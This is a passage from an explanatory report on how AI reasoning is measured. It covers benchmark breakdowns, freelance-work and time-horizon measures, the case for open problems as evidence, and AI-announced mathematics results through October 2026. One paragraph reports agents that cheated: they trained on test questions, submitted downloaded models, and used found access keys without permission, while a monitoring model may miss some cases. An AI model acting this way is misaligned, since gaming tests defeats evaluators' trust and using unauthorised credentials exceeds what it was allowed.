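| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 36.2 | 0.225 | 25.5 | 5.7 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 43.3 | 0.184 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 71.5 | 0.106 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 87.0 | 0.093 | 41.0 | 3.8 |
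| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 70.2 | 0.090 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 85.0 | 0.075 | 75.9 | 5.7 |

The last column adds up to 23.1 rather than the 23.2 Rank and colleagues report because of rounding. Claude roughly tripled the raw models' score of 7.5 but remained far below the official models' 51.1, which the companies' own engineers achieved with much more time and computing power.

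The result looks weaker when broken down by test. The raw models score 18.1 without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. Claude's lead over that score comes entirely from function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to software). On the other six tests combined, the models Claude trained did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples.

Version 1.2 of the benchmark drops function calling, leaving six tasks, and *RSI-Prime* (2026) lists their weights. With those weights, Claude's March results come to about 18.9, compared with 19.4 for the raw models with examples. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from the same month as *RSI-Prime*, still uses all seven tasks, so the two papers' overall scores aren't comparable.

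Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version got 67%. That is impressive for ten hours' work, but Google was trying to make a model good at many things, and the agent only had to do well on one test.

Agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Some used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A separate language model checks for cheating and gives any agent it catches the raw model's score, but it may miss some cases. Any measured score has this weakness to some extent, because an agent working to raise it may find a way that the test's designers never intended.

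### Paid work and longer tasks

Most jobs have no single number to improve. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures whether a client would accept an AI's work. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's instructions, any files the freelancer received, and what the freelancer delivered.

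An AI agent gets the same instructions and files that a freelancer was given. Human evaluators then compare the two results and judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects that pass. The median project had taken a person more than 11 hours, so passing requires much more than answering one question well. The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%. Many attempts failed for basic reasons, such as handing in a damaged file or leaving out part of the work.

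When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model, about 16 times the first record, and around 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The projects are a better guide to economic usefulness than most exams, but they are still self-contained. They don't require winning a client's trust, clarifying a vague request, or revising a design repeatedly as the client changes course.

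Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, used a stricter standard. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and asked whether they did as well as it expects from an employee. None did, including Fable 5.2. A model can evidently do a substantial share of freelance projects acceptably and still fall short of what an employer expects from staff.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time.

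Researchers find the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is more useful to people who need a model to be reliable, and it is much shorter (15 minutes in this example).

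Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour by early 2025. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. The margin of error ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. So this measure can saturate like an exam, but the sign is an imprecise estimate instead of a score of 100%.

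The horizon describes how long a task would take a person, and the model may finish it in minutes. The human times come from people who were new to the project, working on tidy tasks that a program can usually grade. In one comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore only match what a maintainer could do in a fraction of that time.

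OpenAI's FrontierScience, published in December 2025, tests this kind of open-ended work in a format closer to an exam. Its research tier has 60 problems, written by scientists with PhDs to resemble pieces of real research. Each problem has a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, worth 10 points in total. An answer with at least 7 points counts as a success. A language model grades the answers, which makes the test much cheaper to repeat than First Proof. But answers can only earn points for things the rubric's author thought of, so an original approach like ProofCouncil's to the heat equation might lose points.

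### Whether gains carry over to work that is hard to grade

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems that a computer can check, so one might expect the models to improve fastest on those problems. If so, rising scores in mathematics and programming would be a poor guide to progress in fields such as management or history.

Some results fit this worry. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on FrontierScience's Olympiad tier, which has short answers, and 25% on the research tier, though the research problems may be harder. METR found a clearer gap in August 2025, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. It lacked things that maintainers would insist on but automatic grading doesn't measure, such as adequate documentation and tests.

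The third batch of First Proof shows a similar gap within single answers, between correctness and the quality of exposition and citation. ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right, yet a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, though First Proof calls this a substantial improvement on earlier models. Exposition and citation are harder to check automatically than a numerical answer, and they seem to be improving more slowly than correctness.

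Human judges grade the work in the Remote Labor Index, and its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The proofs in First Proof can't be graded automatically either. So fast progress is possible outside the tasks that a computer can check. But these scores can't show why the models improved. Developers may have trained them on similar work, with people or other models as graders, in which case little of the gain would come from training on mathematics and programming.

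A better test is to train a model only on checkable problems and see what else improves. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) by training versions of one model on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other fields, but versions trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other things. Among more than 20 existing models, most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere.

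This is fairly good evidence that some of the gains carry over and that the training method matters. However, many of the other tests in the study also had answers that were easy to check, so it is weaker evidence that the gains carry over to managing a project or writing a good essay. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones.

Comparisons between leading models suggest that skill in mathematics carries over only to a limited extent. Despite its record in mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored only about half as high as Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. Ease of grading can't fully explain this, because programs can also grade much of software engineering, where Lee found Astra behind Fable 5.1.

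The set of tasks that are hard to grade may be shrinking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI finds errors in studies of government policy. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. By July 2026, the best model caught 99% on the part of the test with a single error in each paper. That figure doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that flagged every sentence would score 100%. If such checkers become dependable, developers could use them as graders to train models on policy analysis, much as they now train models on mathematics.

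## Why a new result may count for more than matching an expert

In most of the tests so far, somebody had already done the task. First Proof's contributors had already proved their results, and freelancers had completed every project in the Remote Labor Index. Some researchers think an AI system would give stronger evidence of reasoning by producing something new, such as the first proof of a theorem or a cure that no doctor had thought of.

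### The argument in three steps

A high exam score always leaves some doubt about whether the model recalled the answers from its training data. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, points out that a novel prediction by definition can't come straight from that data. If a laboratory then confirms the prediction, there is little room to argue about whether it was right.

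Newness alone isn't enough. A program that multiplies two random 50-digit numbers will almost certainly print a number nobody has written down before, but nobody would call that a discovery. RAND notes that chaining a few well-known facts can give a correct new result, and that the hard part is finding an important one. So the argument works best for open problems, which are questions with no published solution, and especially for those that people have tried hard to answer.

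A new result is also useful in itself. Others can use a model's solution to an open problem, even if the model found it by luck, whereas people learn only about the model when it passes a chemistry exam. For this reason, Dan Romik, a mathematician who comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, calls a benchmark of open problems "organic" rather than "synthetic".

Third, a test made of open problems has no ceiling at human level. An exam score can't go above 100%, and examiners can only ask questions they can answer. Open problems range from those an expert might solve in a few weeks to those no one has solved in a century. Besiroglu and colleagues asked the mathematicians who supplied their open problems how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of solving each one. The answers ran from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years of full-time work, though the mathematicians warned that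 their guesses might be no better than noise.

### Wolf's straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, bases his version of the argument in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) on his own career. He recalls that he was always a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but when he began a PhD he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could come up with only minor variations on what was already in books, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem.

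Wolf was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that AI might produce a century's worth of discoveries in five or ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers." His example of a real breakthrough was Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when nearly everything an astronomer could read contradicted him. Wolf thought language models were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath couldn't reveal this, because they were the sort of exams he used to do well on.

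He wanted tests of whether a model could challenge its own training data, make bold assumptions contrary to fact, form general proposals from tiny hints, and ask questions that open up new research. He suggested that one way to test this would be to see how a model approaches a recent discovery it hasn't read about.

Wolf sets a higher standard than solving an open problem. Some people had told him that AI reached Einstein's level with "move 37", a famously surprising move by a Go program. He replied that the move was still a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and that the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent the game. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks the scientific equivalent of inventing the game is asking truly original questions. He expected AI to produce unusually elegant proofs soon, but said these wouldn't meet his standard either.

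Wolf's evidence about people is weak. He mentions several famous scientists who struggled in their studies, but most people who struggle at school don't transform a science, and Marie Curie came first in her physics degree. But his distinction between answering questions and asking them doesn't depend on those stories. An open problem is a question someone has already asked, so a model could solve many of them and still be, in his terms, a superb student.

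### Patel's question

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why models that had more or less memorised human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and might see a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and thought the models' level of skill was still too low. He had no real answer to why their extra knowledge hadn't made up for it.

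If models know far more than any scientist but discover nothing, their high exam scores may mostly reflect what they know rather than how well they reason. The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (February 2025), he found this less clear and passed on Patel's report that nobody had offered a good answer to the question.

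In April 2025, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can't connect everything they know either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that they share an old root meaning luck until someone points it out. Patel objected that some people do make such connections. His example was David Anthony, who noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for the wheel and the cart, and inferred that they came from a single group of people, which genetic evidence later supported. Alexander replied that Anthony had a good sense of what to compare after years of thinking about the subject, and hadn't compared everything he knew with everything else.

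Arithmetic supports Alexander. A store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Spending one second on each would take a person nearly 16,000 years. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern proposes that AI systems do some of this work in the background. One model would look for a link between two random facts, a second would judge the resulting idea, and the system would add the good ideas to the store. Nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, so Gwern guesses that this could make an answer up to 20 times as expensive. If that is right, models may have lacked the search that discovery requires, or users may have been unwilling to pay for it.

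Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the same conversation as Alexander, suspected that models made few such connections because nobody had trained them to. Patel saw that if only a lack of general intelligence prevents models from using their vast knowledge, a model that gains that intelligence should achieve much more than an equally intelligent person.

The premise of Patel's question is now out of date. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three problems from well-known mathematics lists that people solved with AI's help in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula in particle physics and an internal OpenAI model proved it. In line with Kokotajlo's explanation, METR suggests that the change may have come from training models directly on whether their answers work, as well as on human text.

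METR also looked for signs that discovery as a whole had sped up since January 2026, and the results were mixed:

| Field | Example | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, of which AI found at least 18 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Probable acceleration, but hard to measure |
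| Faster or better algorithms | The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate | No clear acceleration |

A count of papers is a poor measure of discoveries, as METR says. Progress in algorithms may also be somewhat faster than it appears, because AI companies can keep their improvements secret. None of these figures covers the kind of medical connection Patel first asked about.

### Epoch AI's case for open problems

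Writing for Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom say that a model can't reproduce a complete solution to an open problem, because none exists. The more basic advantage, they write, is that success directly measures whether AI can advance a field of research, which is what people want to know. With an exam, people have to infer this from the score.

Besiroglu and colleagues made a similar case when no AI had solved any of the problems on their list. They wrote that any solution would meaningfully advance human knowledge, and they had mathematicians rate the importance of each problem beforehand. These early ratings prevent people from deciding that a problem was trivial only after a machine has solved it.

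By July 2026, Epoch AI thought AI had already shown it could make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One remaining question was how common such results were among the problems mathematicians care about. Answering it requires knowing how many problems were attempted.

Adamczewski and Bloom accept a version of Wolf's complaint. Their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that formulating the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

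### How much a success should change one's mind

An example with invented numbers can show why one new result might count for more than a high exam score, and when it wouldn't. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be an able reasoner, which can work out new solutions, or a recombiner, which can only adapt solutions it has seen. The able reasoner has a 90% chance of passing a certain exam, and the recombiner has a 60% chance. Their chances of solving a given open problem are 10% and 0.5%.

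The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances. For a pass on the exam it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and for a solution to the open problem it is 0.1/0.005 = 20. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. From even odds, a ratio of 20 gives odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 20/21:

| Test | Able reasoner's chance | Recombiner's chance | Ratio for a success | Probability of an able reasoner after a success | After a failure |
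|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Open problem | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 95% | 47% |

Solving the open problem is stronger evidence because the recombiner so rarely does it, even though the able reasoner usually fails too. A sceptic who gave the system a 10% chance of being an able reasoner would move to 69% after it solved the open problem, but only to 14% after it passed the exam. The solved problem multiplies the odds by about 20 and each exam pass multiplies them by 1.5, so it would take eight passes on separate exams to give stronger evidence (1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26). This assumes that the exams are independent, but a system that has seen the material for one exam has often seen the material for the next.

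All this assumes a single attempt. Now suppose that a company tries many problems, doesn't disclose how many, and announces one success. The question becomes how likely each kind of system is to solve at least one:

| Attempts | Able reasoner solves at least one | Recombiner solves at least one | Ratio | Probability of an able reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 5% | 13 | 93% |
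| 100 | Almost 100% | 39% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 87% | 1.16 | 54% |

With 400 attempts, the recombiner's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.87, so the announcement is almost no evidence that the system is an able reasoner. If the company then revealed that the other 399 attempts had failed, the evidence would strongly favor the recombiner, because an able reasoner should have solved about 40 problems and a recombiner about two.

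Hidden failures matter much less when the problem is so hard that a system which only recombines known ideas has almost no chance of solving it. If its chance is one in a million per attempt, 400 attempts give it only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding at least once.

### Objections

Most capable people never discover anything. A good doctor or engineer may spend a whole career applying what others found, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. By the numbers above, failing to solve one open problem is likewise only weak evidence against an ability, lowering its probability from 50% to 47%. Failing an exam lowers it to 20%, so an exam is more useful for ruling an ability out.

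Twenty independent failures, though, would lower the probability to about 12%, so Patel's question had some force when, as Gwern notes, tens of millions of people were seriously using these models. But failures count only if somebody tried, and both Alexander and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had tried properly.

A problem may also be open just because nobody has worked on it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They except a few famous problems, such as the unit distance conjecture, which many papers had addressed. On a neglected problem, the able reasoner's chance of success might be 0.2 and the recombiner's 0.05. The ratio would then be only 4, and a success would raise the probability that the system is an able reasoner from 50% to 80%.

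The obvious remedy is to choose problems that people have seriously attempted. Epoch AI looks for problems that are at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on, even in the least important of its four categories. This helps, but mathematicians have often thought a problem was harder than it was until someone found a short proof.

Some people worry that a computer can find results by search, without any insight. Before they had any solutions to explain, Besiroglu and colleagues conceded that a company that spends a month of supercomputer time on a search might solve a problem with less mathematical insight than expected. Nwadike and colleagues, however, define reasoning itself as a search, though trying every possibility in a fixed order wouldn't qualify. Most interesting problems have far too many possibilities for that approach, so a system has to choose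 where to look. Reports of new results should therefore include the number of candidates the system tried and the cost of the computing.

The objection that all discovery recombines old ideas is harder to answer, because if it is right, an able reasoner may not differ from a recombiner. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, in the commentary published by Epoch AI, pictures existing knowledge as a spiky set of points. Its convex hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. AI has been very good at filling gaps inside the band, often with a technique from a distant field, but Bloom asks whether it can push the band outward. Epoch AI judged in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques.

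But most human results also adapt or recombine existing ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues say that a solution which adapts known results in new ways needs no special caveat, because much of mathematics is like that. One of Wolf's own examples of a breakthrough is Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's proposal to edit genes with CRISPR, a new use for a bacterial defence system that biologists already knew about. Gwern adds that every useful combination becomes an ingredient for others, and cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombination alone can sustain steady innovation.

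It therefore seems better to treat the able reasoner and the recombiner as two ends of a scale. Solving a problem that many experts had tried shows that a system can find a combination they missed, which is valuable whether or not the system invented a technique. Someone has to read the solution to judge how new its ideas are. Bloom suggests asking whether its methods solve other problems or change how people understand the area, and warns that it may take years to find out.

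### What solved problems are a proxy for

The number of solved problems may also become a poor measure of progress in mathematics. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that aiming only to solve as many open problems as possible produces many wrong proofs, so mathematicians must also verify the solutions. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, so somebody must explain it clearly.

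The mathematical community must also absorb and accept the result, since a clear explanation isn't enough if others ignore it. Finally, the result should become part of the definitive theory of its field, stated in its natural generality and with the right proof rather than the first one. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable.

In the past, these goals mostly advanced together. Someone who solved a hard problem often developed a technique to do it, others took it up, and eventually students learned it from textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for progress on the other goals. Tao warns that heavy optimisation can break this link, which is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

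He gives two reasons why AI makes this likely. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it can easily score well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that make good headlines.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, soon provided an extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. But *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty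 of slop". Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet learn much from the proof.

That hardly weakens the proof as evidence of what people and AI can do together, since it couldn't have been recalled, but it does make the result less useful to mathematics. Tao would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification, and thinks people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. On a smaller scale, the website that collects Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has yet vouched for many of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check.

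Better writing by AI may not fully solve this. Tao points out that a proof can be too polished, so that the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones. In papers by people, readers can tell where to slow down from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. As a young man, Tao found Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

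Heavy training on one type of open problem can also make solving such problems weaker evidence of reasoning. A system with little general ability may become good at that type, much as chess programs became good at chess. The recombiner's chance of solving such a problem might then rise from 0.005 to 0.05 while the able reasoner's stayed at 0.1. The ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and a solved problem would be only slightly better evidence than a passed exam.

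## Announced discoveries as case evidence

Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI companies and mathematicians working with AI announced a series of new results, most of them in mathematics. Nobody gathered this evidence under controlled conditions, which is Tao's concern about it. Companies don't report failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts the AI made, how much the computing cost, how much people helped, or how much the solution overlapped with earlier literature.

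### Ten problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions. Weil deleted the post.

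Two mathematicians had run thousands of GPT-5 queries to find existing solutions to Erdős problems. This was useful because a paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or while using different terms. It was evidence that the model could search the literature, but not that it could produce new results. A problem may be listed as open only because the list's keeper doesn't know of an old paper that solves it, so a claim to have solved a listed problem should come with a proper search for earlier solutions.

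### The unit-distance disproof

Bloom was far more impressed in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's favourite conjectures. The conjecture concerns a question from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Placing n points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at unit distance, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by changing which distance in the grid counts as one unit. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these unit distances and gives about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 (65 × 17) instead gives each point 32 such neighbours, but requires a larger grid to hold them.

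The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n, at about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding such arrangements for infinitely many values of n.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the argument. The members of each larger system form a regular lattice in a space made up of f separate planes. Some members have size exactly 1 in every plane, and these can be thought of as steps.

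The construction then takes all the lattice points within a certain range and records only their positions in the first plane. Adding a step to a lattice point gives another lattice point exactly one unit away in the first plane, so a system with many steps produces many unit distances.

As f grows, the numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially. Suppose there were 100^f points and 110^f pairs (invented figures). The number of pairs would then be the number of points raised to the power log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02. This exponent would be the same however large f was, and the conjecture ruled out an exponent that stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

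The hard part is finding ever larger systems that have enough steps and whose lattices don't become too sparse. The model used infinite class field towers, a construction from the 1960s that number theorists knew well. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, a co-author, has since raised the excess to 0.014.

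### What was new in the disproof

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. For example, mathematicians had used class field towers to construct codes and sphere packings. According to Alon and colleagues, the novel step was letting the number systems grow without limit in this problem. Sawin explains that this step was hard to see because any single larger system gives the same bound that Erdős got, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better.

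Another co-author, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample himself, using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but found such arguments hard to keep track of and knew that they often fail. He suspects that AI can pursue them for longer without getting overwhelmed. Most people hadn't looked for a counterexample, because Erdős believed the conjecture. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but never considered trying to disprove it.

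The co-authors disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's, and thinks some specialists will be disappointed that it introduces no new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to bring them together.

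Gowers suggests making such judgements more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If they need k yes-or-no hints and then time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because without the hints they could try all 2ᵏ combinations. Ten hints make about a thousand combinations, and twenty make about a million.

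He guesses that the disproof was fairly easy by this measure. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, though a surprising one, and "generalise the usual construction" is advice that mathematicians follow all the time. He thinks the proof of a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed many more hints. Even so, he would have recommended the AI's paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals.

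The result has also proved useful. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that had followed from it by August. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two others disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, for real numbers.

There is good evidence that the model worked alone. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics, and it produced the proof in one go. People then improved the writing using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Outside mathematicians checked the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later version of the proof, written in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two older theorems without proving them. A second, independent Lean version assumes the same two theorems.

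OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement didn't give the number of failures. Wood warns that people may draw the wrong conclusions if they don't see how often AI produces incorrect proofs.

### From July to September 2026

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three-dimensional space. According to Epoch AI, he said he found it using Claude Fable 5. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

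A computer can easily check a counterexample by calculating the stretching factor and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means nothing can undo the map. The formulas may have been very hard to find, so the problem has a large generator–verifier gap, meaning a solution is much harder to find than to check. But nobody can tell from the formulas how much of the search Alpöge directed.

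On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results from an early version of Astra. One settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In two dimensions, the question is how large a convex shape on graph paper can be if its balance point is the only grid point inside it. The maximum area is 4.5 squares, and the model found the maximum for every dimension. The other results ranged from quantum computing to sphere packing.

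According to OpenAI, the model produced the mathematical arguments, people worked with it to turn them into papers, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the papers total 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step.

OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If the model had also failed on 90 problems at $200 each, the average cost per solution would have been $2,000.

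The claims about novelty changed too. On the day of the release, Willison quoted a claim that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". By 4 August, OpenAI's page described them only as long-standing.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a report that 10,000 AI agents worked on it at a cost of millions of dollars.

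The Navier–Stokes result also exposed a weakness in formal checking. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI may find a different argument while translating its own proof into Lean. Lean then certifies the theorem, but the written proof could still contain a mistake.

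### The October release as data

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. This release is the most informative of the series because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed it four days later. Their percentages give these approximate counts:

| | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of the 4,000 posed |
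|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a released result | 372 | 100% | 9% |
| Fully solved | 234 | 63% | 6% |
| Solved in special cases | 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| With a complete Lean certificate | 156 | 42% | 4% |
| Solved by a counterexample | 78 | 21% | 2% |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 1% | 0.1% |

The success rate is therefore 9% if partial results count and 6% if they don't. Both are well below the 45% OpenAI announced earlier, but still impressive for problems that mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the "top 500" open problems among the apparent proofs, although AI models drew up that ranking.

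The successes are much better evidence when we know the number of attempts. In the earlier example, a recombiner had a 0.5% chance of solving each open problem, so it would solve about 20 out of 4,000. Those chances were invented, but 234 full solutions would be hard to explain as a few lucky successes among many attempts.

Correctness is less certain for the about 216 results without Lean certificates. If all 17 repairs and withdrawals came from that group, they affected 8% of it in four days, before experts had read most of the papers. Repairs are normal in new mathematics, as Leech and colleagues say, but the final number of faulty proofs could be much higher. Even for the certified results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

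Some results also depend on others. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. One of the new papers extends this result to fractions, but its proof relies on two other papers from the same release. A mistake in either could invalidate that proof, so counting all three papers as separate successes would overstate the evidence.

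In May, Gowers wrote that he was relieved to learn that the unit-distance result was a disproof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He also expected AI to solve many problems that people would struggle to explain away as easy. In October, by contrast, only about one result in five was a counterexample, and most were general proofs.

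OpenAI attributed almost all the results to a single agent working from a single prompt. But it published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the others contained. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

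One of the biggest results came from outside this standard procedure and probably needed far more computing. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody could prove any upper limit below 1 for their real parts. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8.

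As a result, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is 10¹⁴, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10⁸. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Two proofs in November

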